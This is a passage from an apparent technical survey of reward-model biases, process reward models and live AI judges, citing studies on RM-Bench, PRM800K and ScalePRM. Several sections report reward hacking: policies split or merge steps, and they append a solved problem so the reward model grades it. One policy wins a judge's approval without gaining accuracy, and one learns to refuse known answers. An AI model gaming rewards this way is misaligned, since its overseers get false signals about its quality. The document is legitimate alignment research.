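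The reward models seem to have copied annotators' preference for lists but exaggerated their preference for jargon. In a sample of the training data, when just one of two answers used a list, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time. The reward models and people both favored lists, so they conflicted in only about 15% of the test pairs for that feature. For jargon, the annotators' preference in the training data was only 54.4%, yet the reward models conflicted with people on more than half of the test pairs.

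The reward models chose sycophantic answers about as often as people did, but their choices differed from the majority's on 40.6% of the pairs. A developer needs to compare verdicts pair by pair, because similar overall rates can hide disagreements.

If the overseer spends half an hour on each pair, judging 100 pairs would take 50 hours per feature, or 2% of a 2,500-hour labeling budget. The results show which remedy to try. Better training can correct a bias that only the reward model has, but a bias learned from the overseer's verdicts requires better verdicts, for instance from an overseer who can check facts.

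### Tests that separate style from content

Ordinary accuracy can't show whether a reward model relies on style, because better answers often have better style too. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) varies correctness and style separately. GPT-4o wrote right and wrong answers to 1,327 prompts about general knowledge, mathematics, code and safety. Each answer came in three versions: concise, detailed, and detailed with formatting. The right answer has the more elaborate style in Easy comparisons, the styles match in Normal ones, and the wrong answer has the more elaborate style in Hard ones.

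In one example, a reward model gave a score of 4.48 to a correct description of Schrödinger's cat, a thought experiment about quantum superposition. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the description wrong but lowered its score only to 4.47. Adding a clause to the wrong version raised the score to 4.66.

Of the nearly 40 reward models tested, the one with the best average was right 89.0% of the time on Easy, 74.7% on Normal and 46.6% on Hard, which is below the 50% expected from guessing. Another model scored higher on Hard (69.4%) than on Easy (57.5%), so a high Hard score can also come from a bias against elaborate answers. In a comparison of four reward models, those that did better on Hard chat questions produced policies that relied less on style.

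Newer reward models still have these problems. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, including the top model on the RewardBench 2 benchmark. On school math problems, they compared an incorrect answer with a concise correct one, then with a wordy version of that correct answer. The oldest model favored wordy answers. Several newer ones, trained on data chosen to remove that bias, penalized them and sometimes scored a concise wrong answer above a wordy correct one.

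All five reward models also penalized uncertainty. Adding "I'm not entirely sure" to the correct answer lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6%. To test sycophancy, the researchers used only questions that the reward model could answer correctly, and added a user's wrong suggestion to the prompt. The models then favored the wrong answer 24% to 63% of the time.

Benchmarks can also contain surface features that predict their labels. *UNMASK* (2026) describes an automatic search for such features in RewardBench 2. In one part of the benchmark, nine of the ten strongest features were not words, and most concerned length or formatting. In the safety part, an apologetic refusal predicted the label every time it appeared. A reward model could get some of its score from these features. Separately, *RewardBench 2* (2025) states that good benchmark accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for successful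 policy training.

### Paired counterexamples

Rewriting answers can produce exceptions to a surface pattern without using more of the expert's time. For example, a language model can pad a rejected answer with filler, and the expert's verdict should still hold. Training on the padded answer with that verdict teaches the reward model that a long answer can be rejected.

Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained their reward models on pairs like this for each of the five features. Average conflict with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, with almost no change in general benchmark accuracy. Conflict fell by 22.8 points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. The original models had not favored lists or sycophancy more than people did, so the extra training overcorrected. A developer should therefore compare the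 reward model with the overseer before deciding whether to train it toward or away from a feature.

This approach works for any feature that a language model can change without affecting quality, as long as someone has thought to test for it. If the rewriting also improves the answer, the labels will be false.

Other methods don't require a list of features. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) pairs two answers with a question that neither one answers and labels them a tie, so the reward model should learn that length and polish don't matter by themselves. Singhal and colleagues paired an answer to the prompt with a good answer to a different prompt and labeled the first as better. The correlation between length and reward fell from 0.72 to 0.35 on web questions, and accuracy didn't fall on any of the three tasks. The policy trained with this reward model beat the standard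 one in 58% of comparisons on technical questions but only 44% in conversations.

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, train a decoder to infer a prompt's intent from an answer. Generic padding does not make the intent easier to infer, so the decoder's error can help steer the reward model toward content that depends on the prompt. The decoder picked the shorter, less sycophantic answer with 87.7% accuracy. These methods are best suited to removing features that would look good under any prompt. They are less likely to remove agreement with a particular user's mistake, because that agreement depends on the prompt.

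### Labels where length and quality disagree

A developer can also change which comparisons the overseer sees. The developer can't know before the verdict whether the longer answer is worse, but can measure length and choose pairs of equal length, so that length can't explain the overseer's choice. The developer can also send the overseer pairs where the reward model scores the longer answer higher but a quick check of the content indicates that the shorter one is better.

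Correcting the imbalance afterward wastes expensive labels. In the example with 900 ordinary pairs and 100 exceptions, a developer could discard 800 ordinary pairs, leaving only 200 labels. Giving each exception nine times the weight keeps all 1,000 labels but reduces the effective sample size to 360.

Singhal and colleagues balanced their data by discarding pairs. On technical questions, this removed the correlation with length. The resulting policy won 57% of comparisons with the standard one while writing answers of 148 tokens instead of 257. On web questions, the reward model's accuracy fell to 52.6%, close to guessing. In the conversation data, the correlation with length hardly changed.

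*Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) reweighted about 74,500 existing pairs more selectively. They estimated how extra weight on each pair would change the reward model's loss on the three levels of RM-Bench. They then calculated weights that should make the model worse on Easy and better on Hard, and retrained it with those weights. About 5% of the pairs got a negative weight, so they swapped the preferred and rejected answers in those pairs.

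| RM-Bench domain | Easy, before → after | Normal, before → after | Hard, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 90.5% → 65.5% | 73.2% → 74.3% | 29.9% → 65.9% |
| Code | 73.0% → 73.2% | 52.2% → 52.9% | 29.1% → 29.4% |
| Mathematics | 88.7% → 77.3% | 60.6% → 58.4% | 21.4% → 35.2% |
| Safety, harmful requests | 99.1% → 92.8% | 98.6% → 99.4% | 96.9% → 99.8% |
| Safety, harmless requests | 96.3% → 52.2% | 92.2% → 75.4% | 74.9% → 89.1% |

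In chat, the reward model became almost equally accurate on Easy and Hard. Its accuracy on code didn't change. It had been barely better than chance on code even when styles matched, so removing the style cue probably left it with no better signal for finding bugs.

Reweighting also caused a new problem with harmless requests that sound alarming, where the right response is a full answer and the wrong one is a refusal. Wang and colleagues traced much of the damage to a small group of training pairs in which a short refusal had lost. The winning answers in those pairs were justifiably longer, but the method treated their length as part of the bias. Weights based on length alone did much worse. They overcorrected, leaving the model more accurate on Hard than on Easy, and did more harm on RewardBench 2. Overall accuracy on RM-Bench fell only slightly, from 66.9% to 66.4%. The method used RM-Bench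 to choose the weights, so its gains on that benchmark may be larger than they would be elsewhere.

### Penalties and edits for known cues

Subtracting points for length is the simplest correction, but it can disrupt training. When Singhal and colleagues added a length penalty, the policy's reward did not improve on two of the three tasks. On the third, answers became shorter, but the penalized policy won only 44% of comparisons with the standard one.

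Fein and colleagues instead edit the reward model's internal state, *h*, just before it becomes a score. They subtract the average state for concise correct answers from the average for wordy correct answers to find a direction, *p*, that represents wordiness. The corrected state is

*h*′ = *h* − *α*(*p* · *h*)*p*

where *p* has length 1, and *α* = 1 removes everything along that direction. In the oldest reward model, this reduced the correlation between length and reward from 0.61 to 0.07. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%. Similar edits reduced the penalty for uncertainty, but they failed on sycophancy. The edit couldn't reduce agreement with mistaken users without also reducing agreement with correct ones or causing other problems. The five reward models also showed weak preferences for the writing styles of particular language models, which Fein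 and colleagues think are too entangled with content for a simple edit to remove.

*BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses a bank of such edits for several named features and selects the ones that most affect scores on a new dataset, without needing new verdicts. Across five reward models, average accuracy on RM-Bench Hard rose from about 53% to 61%, while retraining on extra data raised it to at most 57%. On a set of human preferences in which style conflicted with the preferred answer, accuracy rose from about 33% to 51%, so the edits removed much of the preference for the wrong answer but left the reward models no better than chance at finding the right one.

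### Ensembles

An ensemble averages the scores of several reward models. This helps when they make different mistakes. Suppose each of *k* models has errors with variance *σ*² and the errors of any two models have correlation *ρ*. The variance of the average error is

*σ*² [*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*) / *k*]

If the models' errors have a correlation of 0.6, averaging five models reduces the error variance to 68% of a single model's, and averaging 100 reduces it to about 60%. Adding more models can't remove the error they share. For example, models trained on the same 1,000 labels may all learn that longer answers are better.

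Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles reduced over-optimization but didn't eliminate it, because all members sometimes made similar errors. Ensembles worked better when their members differed from the start of pretraining than when they differed only in fine-tuning. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a mathematical guarantee for ensembles of unbiased reward models, but notes that developers often fine-tune all the members from one base model, which may give them correlated errors.

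Disagreement among the reward models in an ensemble doesn't reveal the errors they all share. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that some of these errors are harmless. If every model adds two points to all answers to a prompt, the order of the answers stays the same. But a policy can exploit an error that adds two points only to the longer answer, and the models will still agree if they all make it. A developer who buys labels only where the models disagree could therefore miss the most widely shared shortcut.

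### Training on the reasons

Written reasons can rule out a surface feature that the verdict alone would leave as a possible basis for the decision. They can't do this if the reward model writes them to justify a shortcut. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) call this problem rationale drift in *RightDiff* and try to prevent it by rewarding the model for finding the right differences between two answers.

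A larger model first lists the differences between the answers and marks each as material or immaterial. Length and formatting count as immaterial unless the prompt asks for them. The model then writes grading criteria from this list without seeing the answers, which makes it harder to fit the criteria to an answer it already prefers. The researchers keep only examples in which the model's final choice matches the human label and its quotations are accurate. The differences and criteria from these examples become a reference list.

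The reward model trains on these examples, then earns a reward during reinforcement learning of

*R* = *C* × (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + …) / *K*

where *C* is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, *K* is the number of items on the reference list, and each *s* measures how well one of the model's points matches an item. With four items and matches of 1, 0.8 and 0.6, a correct verdict earns 0.6. A correct verdict based only on length earns nothing if length isn't on the list. Each point can match only one item, and the model gets no credit for points beyond the first *K*, so vague statements and long lists don't pay.

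The 8-billion-parameter version scored 76.1% on RM-Bench, while the best single-number model in the comparison scored 67.7%. On the original RewardBench, which doesn't vary style separately, the single-number model led 90.4% to 86.1%. The models had different training data and designs, so the new reward may not account for the whole gain on RM-Bench.

This method can discourage cues that nobody has named, because any difference missing from the reference list earns no credit, but it depends on that list being right. When labels are expensive, an expert's own critiques could replace the larger model's lists. But if the expert praises an answer for sounding authoritative, training on those critiques will teach the reward model to favor answers that sound authoritative.

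## Process reward models as learned step-by-step review

When an overseer rejects a ten-step proof, the verdict doesn't show which step was wrong, which gives a reward model room to learn a shortcut instead. A reviewer who marks the first bad step leaves much less to guess. Process reward models (PRMs) learn from such marks and score every step of a solution, while outcome reward models (ORMs) score only the whole. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) defines both as probabilities. For a question *q* and a solution with steps *x*₁ … *x*ₙ, they are

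ORM: *p* = *P*(the final answer is correct | *q*, *x*₁ … *x*ₙ)

PRM: *p*ₜ = *P*(step *x*ₜ is correct | *q*, *x*₁ … *x*ₜ)

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) point out in *Let's Verify Step by Step* that, without an answer key, judging a solution amounts to looking for its first mistake. An expert who has done that can mark where the mistake is with almost no extra work. For a ten-step solution, this label has 11 possible values, one for each step and one for no mistake, so it can carry about 3.5 bits, compared with one bit for a verdict of right or wrong.

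### How a model learns to review steps

The usual procedure has four parts:

1. The policy writes its solution one step per line, so that a program can split it.
2. A reviewer labels each step as correct, incorrect or neutral. Neutral covers ambiguous cases, such as a valid step that misleads the reader.
3. A language model learns to predict the label at the end of each step. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the loss is the same cross-entropy that ORMs use, but it counts only the tokens at step boundaries.
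4. A formula combines the step scores into one score for the solution.

Here is an invented solution to the question "What is 16/64 + 1/2?"

| Step | Reviewer's label | PRM's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Simplify 16/64 first. | Correct | 0.98 |
| 2. Cross out the 6 in 16 and the 6 in 64, which leaves 1/4. | Incorrect | 0.10 |
| 3. Rewrite 1/2 as 2/4. | None | 0.95 |
| 4. Add 1/4 and 2/4 to get 3/4. | None | 0.97 |

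The answer is right only by luck, because crossing out digits is not a valid way to simplify a fraction. An ORM trained on final answers learns to give solutions like this one high scores, and might give it 0.95. The product of the PRM's step scores is 0.98 × 0.10 × 0.95 × 0.97 = 0.09, and their minimum is 0.10. If the same trick had led to a wrong answer, a good ORM would also give a low score, but the score wouldn't show where the solution failed.

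The product estimates the chance that every step is correct, so it penalizes long solutions. A solution with twenty sound steps at 0.97 each scores 0.544, slightly below the 0.548 for a four-step solution with three steps at 0.97 and a doubtful one at 0.60. The minimum scores the first solution 0.97 and the second 0.60, but it would still be 0.60 if the second had five such doubtful steps. The choice made little difference in Lightman and colleagues' main test, where accuracy was 78.2% with the product and 77.6% with the minimum.

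### Experiments with human labels

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) compared process and outcome supervision on grade-school problems. Annotators marked the first major mistake in each of 1,560 solutions. Steps before the mistake counted as correct and the rest as incorrect, which gave 9,856 labels. At test time, a 70-billion-parameter policy generated 96 solutions to each problem, and a reward model helped choose one.

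| Policy training | Reward model that helps choose | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a faulty step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating human solutions | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitating human solutions | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning with the ORM | ORM | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning with the PRM | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% |
| Reinforcement learning on final answers, no imitation | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% |

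The policy in the last row often reached right answers through bad reasoning. In one solution, it wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and still counted the face masks correctly.

The PRM had no clear advantage over the ORM. The rates in the last column are also noisy. The 3.4% would be 0% if both raters had to find a mistake, and 6.8% if one was enough. The ORM did well because it had learned something close to step review. Its predictions matched the human step labels 85% of the time, but matched the outcome labels it had trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognizing a sound step is easier for a model than working out the final answer. They expect this to hold less well outside mathematics, where bad steps can help a policy get good results. For example, manipulating a user may raise the user's reported satisfaction.

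At OpenAI, Lightman and colleagues used harder competition problems, a model based on GPT-4 and about 80 times as many labels. Their dataset, PRM800K, has roughly 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. The labelers knew each problem's final answer but didn't see a reference solution that might have biased them toward one method. For most of the data collection, they stopped labeling each solution at its first incorrect step.

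The PRM then picked one of 1,860 solutions to each of 500 held-out problems, and its pick was right 78.2% of the time. It beat both the ORM and majority voting, which takes the most common answer, and its lead grew with the number of solutions. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions to each, the PRM was right 72.9% of the time, the ORM 63.8% and majority voting 61.3%. On the easiest problems of the main test, the ORM, unlike the PRM, got slightly worse as the number of solutions grew, because a larger pool contained more wrong solutions that it could score too highly.

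### Using a large PRM to label data for smaller ones

That comparison was confounded because the ORM and the PRM had trained on different solutions. Repeating it with matched data would have required far more human labels, so the researchers used their large PRM in place of human labelers. They had it label up to 200 solutions per problem, then trained small reward models on those labels. This distills oversight in two stages, from people to a large reward model and from that model to small ones.

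When trained on the same solutions, small models given step labels chose right answers more often than those given outcome labels, at every dataset size. ORMs trained on the large PRM's overall judgments of each solution also beat those trained on the answer key, probably because the large PRM could reject solutions that reached the right answer through bad reasoning.

The large PRM's own errors could carry over to the small models. It was biased toward approving steps, so the researchers counted a step as incorrect whenever the PRM gave it more than a 20% chance of being wrong. The PRM still missed some mistakes. In a problem about two people exchanging colored balls, a solution counted five favorable outcomes instead of ten, and the PRM accepted the step.

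The simulated labels also made it practical to test active selection. A small PRM scored 1,000 solutions per problem. Of those sent for labeling, 80% were the wrong-answer solutions it rated highest, each of which contained at least one mistake it had probably missed. Lightman and colleagues estimate that each label chosen this way was worth about 2.6 random ones. The method relied partly on an answer key to identify wrong answers automatically, which an expert reviewing research plans doesn't have. The researchers also tried retraining the small PRM as labels came in, but the process was unstable and brought no improvement.

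### Monte Carlo estimates

Most later projects have tried to avoid human labels. In Monte Carlo estimation, a model instead finishes the solution from a given step several times, say eight, and a program checks the final answers. If six are right, the step's soft label is 6/8, or 0.75. A hard label counts the step as correct if at least one continuation reaches the right answer.

This measures how promising the position is, not whether the step is correct. In the fraction example, nearly every continuation after the false cancellation would still reach 3/4, so the worst step would get a label near 1. A wrong step that the model later corrects 20% of the time has an 83% chance of at least one success in eight attempts. Correct steps can be mislabeled too. If a problem is so hard that the model succeeds only 10% of the time from a correct step, all eight attempts fail 43% of the time, giving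 the step a hard label of "incorrect".

*An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) adjusts for difficulty by dividing the success rate after a step by the success rate from the start of the problem. If the rate falls from 80% to 20%, the ratio is 0.25 and the step looks bad, even though some continuations succeed. The method still needs human labels to set the cutoff, and it can't detect a wrong step that doesn't harm the answer.

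Each ten-step solution needs 80 continuations, and *P2S* (2026) notes that the method scales poorly as reasoning gets longer. When oversight is expensive, checking the answers is a larger obstacle. If an expert had to spend 30 minutes judging each continuation, labeling one ten-step solution would take 40 hours.

### Strong-model judges and agreement filtering

A large language model can instead read the solution and mark the steps directly. *SCAN* (2025) describes this as distilling the large model's ability to detect errors into a smaller PRM. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues at Alibaba compared the sources of labels by training 7-billion-parameter PRMs on each (*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, 2025).

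They tested the PRMs on ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 solutions in which experts have marked the first wrong step, if there is one. Its F1 score combines how often a PRM finds the first mistake in a faulty solution with how often it approves a sound one. They also had each PRM choose among eight solutions to each problem from seven other benchmarks.

| Source of step labels | Training examples | ProcessBench F1 | Right answers when choosing from eight |
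|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo, public dataset | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3% |
| Monte Carlo, new dataset | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Judgments by a 72-billion-parameter model | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Human labels (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The PRM trained on human labels was the best at locating mistakes, even though it had the fewest labels. It also generalized to harder problems than the ones people had labeled. On Olympiad-level questions, its F1 was 44.3, against 36.1 for the PRM trained on model judgments and 19.8 for the better PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels.

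The ranking in the last column is nearly the opposite, and majority voting, at 66.2%, beat every PRM. Choosing among answers rewards a PRM for predicting whether the final answer is right. The policy often reached right answers through faulty steps, so a PRM that correctly rejects those solutions loses points. Zhang and colleagues examined several public PRMs and found that for more than 40% of solutions, the lowest score fell on the last step, which contains the answer. These PRMs were behaving much like ORMs. A developer who wants step review should therefore test directly whether a PRM can find faulty steps.

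The two automatic methods make different mistakes, so the researchers kept only the solutions on which both located the first error at the same step, about 40% of the data. A PRM trained on this smaller set did about as well as one trained on all of the large model's judgments, and much better than one trained on the Monte Carlo labels. Their final 7-billion-parameter PRM was trained on a larger filtered dataset and reached an F1 of 73.5, well above the 56.5 of a PRM trained on human labels. The human labels were for solutions by an older OpenAI model, which may account for part of the difference. But enough filtered machine labels seem to train a better PRM than a limited supply of human ones, at least in mathematics.

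General-purpose models are hard to beat at this task. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 87.9 when simply prompted to find the first error. A PRM is worth training only if it is much cheaper to run than such a judge.

### Implicit process rewards

Another approach gets step scores from outcome labels alone. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) defines a solution's reward as

*r*(*y*) = log [*π*(*y*) / *π*ᵣ(*y*)]

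where *π*(*y*) is the probability that the model in training gives to solution *y*, and *π*ᵣ(*y*) is the probability from a fixed reference model. Training raises this reward for right solutions and lowers it for wrong ones. The log-probability of a text is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the reward splits exactly into a contribution from each step. If three steps contribute 0.4, −1.5 and 0.2, the total is −0.9 and the second step takes most of the blame. Adding Monte Carlo step labels to the training data brought no further improvement.

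PRIME (2025) applies this idea during reinforcement learning. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), it updates the implicit PRM on every batch of rollouts, using only whether their final answers were right. It then adds the resulting step rewards to the outcome reward. The PRM therefore adapts as the policy changes, without new step labels.

The split is mathematically exact, but training doesn't ensure that the step containing the error gets the blame. Zhang and colleagues tested two implicit PRMs on ProcessBench, and both had an F1 of about 31, lower than all but one of the PRMs in the table. PRIME may still help a policy learn, since rewards can be useful on average without locating each mistake. PRIME also depends on an answer key or another source of outcome verdicts.

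### ScalePRM: step labels without an answer key

Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, produced step labels without human reviewers or known answers. One model wrote eight solutions to each of 8,000 problems. A 32-billion-parameter model then reviewed each solution 16 times, and a majority vote decided the label for each step. The researchers trained 14-billion-parameter PRMs on the results.

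The best PRM scored 67.5 on ProcessBench, compared with 63.9 after training on single reviews. It also beat a PRM whose labels came from a reviewer with access to the correct answer, which scored 66.4. That reviewer approved flawed steps in solutions that ended correctly and rejected sound steps in those that didn't, apparently because it had the answer.

The researchers also labeled 788 steps themselves. Single reviews matched their labels 76% of the time, and the majority vote matched 89% of the time. If every review had an independent 76% chance of being right, a majority of 16 would be right about 98% of the time. The shortfall suggests that the reviewer makes some mistakes consistently, and voting can't correct those.

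This is the most relevant result for tasks without an answer key, although all the experiments were in mathematics. Rahman and colleagues point out that the method could extend to open-ended tasks because it never uses the answer. It is an open question whether a model's repeated reviews of a legal argument would be as reliable.

### From ranking answers to training policies

Outcome rewards give a lucky search as much credit as a derivation, a gap that step review could fill. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) conjectures that this teaches models to guess an answer and check whether it fits. The paper recommends penalizing bad methods during training but hasn't tested this.

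A PRM that chooses well among finished solutions may still fail at training a policy, because training pushes the policy toward steps that the PRM overrates. DeepSeek abandoned PRMs early in developing R1, its 2025 reasoning model. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) lists the reasons from DeepSeek's report: in general reasoning, it is hard to define a step or tell whether an intermediate step is correct, and a learned process reward "inevitably leads to reward hacking" and needs repeated retraining. DeepSeek trained the first version of R1 using rules that checked the answer and its format. It did use a learned reward model for helpfulness, and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports reward hacking there too.

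Part of the trouble is that reinforcement learning usually adds up the rewards for a solution's steps. If each approved step earns 0.9, ten trivial extra steps earn 9 more. A method called PURE uses the minimum step reward instead of the sum, so harmless padding gains nothing. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives each step a reward of log *p*ₜ, where *p*ₜ is the step's score. This reward is never positive, so an extra step can't raise the total, which is the log of the product of the step scores. But every sound step scored at 0.97 lowers the total by about 0.03, so the policy gains by putting its reasoning into fewer steps.

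Rahman and colleagues found that policies exploited step rewards both by splitting steps and by merging them. In one version, 40% of the reward was the share of steps that the PRM approved. A failed solution with three approved steps out of four would earn 0.4 × 3/4 = 0.30. Splitting each approved step into five would make it 15 out of 16 and raise the reward to 0.375, and policies did learn to split simple operations this way. When another version divided each step's reward by the number of steps, policies put whole solutions into a single step. Without format rules, policies appended an unrelated problem they had already solved. The PRM graded that problem instead and gave perfect scores, while accuracy on the test problems fell almost to zero.

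With the format rules in place, the best ScalePRM policy averaged 47.4% on six mathematics tests, against 43.9% for one trained with the answer key. The policy's reward was the PRM's final verdict on the whole solution, so this gain doesn't show that step rewards help. On three of the tests, policies trained the same way averaged 33.5% with an ORM, 34.0% with a PRM that only marked steps, and 41.1% with a PRM that also explained each mark. Most of the benefit therefore came from the written explanations. One version that used the marks directly added about three points. It gave no credit to faulty steps in successful solutions and no blame to sound steps in failed ones. It also led to padding unless the researchers penalized extra steps.

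Reward models that learn to write critiques can show the same behavior. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a model that earned a process reward for matching human critiques began to repeat its points. Its process reward rose while its verdicts got worse.

### Process rewards in 2026

Newer methods use process rewards more selectively. If all the sampled answers to a problem are wrong, they get the same outcome reward and the policy learns nothing from them. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (Gan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses the PRM only in that case.

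They also change what the PRM predicts. PRM800K's labels mostly stop at the first error, but current reasoning models often notice a mistake and go back. The new PRM estimates two probabilities for each step: *α*, that it breaks a valid line of reasoning, and *β*, that it repairs a broken one. The chance that the reasoning is valid after step *t* is

*p*ₜ = *p*ₜ₋₁(1 − *α*ₜ) + (1 − *p*ₜ₋₁)*β*ₜ

A bad step with *α* = 0.9 cuts this chance from 1 to 0.1. If the next step has *α* = 0.05 and *β* = 0.8, the chance recovers to 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.815. A product of step scores could never rise again after a bad step. The formula also links every step to the end of the solution, so the PRM can learn from cheap outcome labels as well as human step labels. The PRM used only 20% of PRM800K.

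| Reward | Average on six mathematics tests |
|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 59.2% |
| Answer check only | 63.0% |
| Answer check and a standard PRM trained on human step labels | 59.0% |
| Answer check and the Alibaba PRM | 63.3% |
| Answer check and the new PRM | 65.4% |

The standard PRM eliminated the benefit of training, even though it was active only when every sampled answer had failed. The new PRM's lead over answer checking comes entirely from one competition exam, AIME, where accuracy rose from 23.3% to 38.9%. On the other five tests combined, the new PRM did slightly worse. The method looks promising on hard problems, where all the sampled answers are most likely to fail, but results from a single exam are weak evidence for this.

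A developer with an answer key may not need a PRM for this. *GRAIL* (Pala, Toh and Poria, 2026) calculates how sensitive the policy's final answer is to each token in its reasoning and trains more strongly on the tokens that influence the answer more. Across five models, this raised average accuracy by 3.6 points over ordinary training, without step labels or a second model. But sensitivity doesn't measure correctness, since a false step can influence an answer as much as a sound one.

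Reliable process rewards seem to help. *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026) used logic puzzles with known solution steps. Training on final answers alone made models worse at abductive reasoning (inferring the likely explanation for a set of facts), but giving 20% of the reward for matching the known steps prevented the decline. A program checked the steps, so the policy had no learned judge to exploit.

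### Tasks whose steps are hard to define or judge

Mathematics suits step review unusually well, because a false line usually spoils what follows and experts agree on which lines are false. Other tasks lack one or both of these properties. An AI agent booking a trip might open the wrong web page, learn something useful there and recover. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that the correctness of a single agent action isn't clear-cut, so PRMs for agents estimate it from the task's eventual outcome. This is the Monte Carlo approach again, and it likewise doesn't separate a sound step from a promising position. The paper instead proposes using a program to check whether each step meets a declared specification, which works only for the parts of a task that someone can specify.

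In writing, even the unit of review is uncertain. A dull paragraph may set up a story's ending, and a research plan's choice of control group may look fine until the research question changes on the fourth page. Taking the minimum or the product of paragraph scores would penalize the story for its dull paragraph and miss the problem in the plan. An expert could still mark the passage where a plan goes wrong, and a critic in a debate often does this already. For example, the mistake in the tree-building program that Elasky and colleagues published was in a single check. Such marks could help train a reward model even if nobody combines them into a score.

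*Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (Gorbett and Shirazi, 2026) scores every token, so it doesn't need to define steps. The reward is higher when a second language model assigns the token a higher probability. Policies trained this way on open-ended requests beat their starting versions in 52.5% to 71.4% of comparisons. The policies were small, with at most 1.5 billion parameters. The reward also measures how predictable the text is to the second model, which is a poor substitute for an expert looking for an unexpected flaw.

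Step review also requires a reviewer who understands the steps. Uesato and colleagues give the example of computer chip layouts, which an AI can improve by measuring power use and area even if no engineer can explain why a placement is good. A PRM for that task would need detailed expert knowledge, and it might reject useful moves that experts didn't understand. Uesato and colleagues suggest improving the reviewers through amplification or debate.

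The safety case for accepting these costs is that step-by-step review can remove some harmful incentives. An assistant rewarded for a user's overall satisfaction could benefit from steering that user toward preferences that are easier to satisfy. If a reviewer instead judges each action when the assistant takes it, later changes in the user's preferences don't affect the reward, so training doesn't encourage the assistant to cause them. This argument assumes that the reviewer ignores results when judging an action, but a PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels scores each step by predicting the result. Uesato and colleagues also caution that a model's written steps may not reflect the computation that produced its answer, in which case even an accurate PRM reviews only the text.

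## Keeping the overseer in the training loop

A process reward model is still a learned imitation of its reviewers' judgments, so a policy can exploit its mistakes, as it can with any other reward model. Developers can instead have a cheap language model judge every rollout during training. They can also keep the reward model and have the overseer check a random sample of its scores, or train the policy directly on written critiques.

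### A live judge and a learned copy of it

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) compared a live judge with a reward model trained on the same judge's verdicts. The judge was the smallest version of Google's PaLM 2, and a policy of the same size learned to summarize Reddit posts. To provide training data for the reward model, the judge compared pairs of summaries in advance. In the live version, it rated each new summary from 1 to 10, and the reward was the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one. If the judge gave 7 a probability of 0.6 and 8 a probability of 0.4, the reward was 7.4 before rescaling.

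People preferred the live-judged policy to the starting policy 74% of the time, against 68% for the policy trained on the reward model. In a direct comparison, they preferred the live-judged policy 60% of the time. Lee and colleagues suspect that the reward model failed to capture some of the judge's preferences and became less accurate as the policy changed. The experiment can't separate these causes, and the switch from comparisons to ratings may have mattered too.

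A judge that labels data only once can be much larger than one that scores outputs throughout training. The largest PaLM 2 agreed with people on 78.0% of summary pairs, and the smallest on 62.7%. But the policy trained with a reward model distilled from the largest judge beat the starting policy 71% of the time, no more often than the policy trained directly on the small judge's scores. On this task, using the judge directly instead of a reward model that imitates it seems to have helped about as much as using a far better judge.

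A live judge has no training set for the policy's outputs to drift away from, but its flaws are as fixed as a reward model's. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained Qwen3 policies directly on a judge model's verdicts about their answers to school math problems. The share of answers that the judge passed rose from 72% to 94%, while true accuracy stayed at 20%.

A policy can also amplify a judge's excessive strictness. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". A language model judged whether answers were correct, and the policy earned 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and 0.5 for "I don't know". In one setup, the 750 training questions included 12 about capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia, that the policy answered correctly. The researchers had made the judge strict,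 and it rejected 11 of those answers. After training, the policy refused to name 98% of the 187 former-state capitals it could name before, none of which had appeared in training. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", the policy could still name 94% of the capitals it had refused.

Overall accuracy and refusal rates didn't reveal the problem. A majority vote of five judges caused nearly the same loss, because the judges shared the doubt.

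### Training a critic alongside the policy

A critic can adapt to the policy even if the judge can't. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, published in August 2026. The policy was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve about two-thirds of the competition-style math problems on its own.

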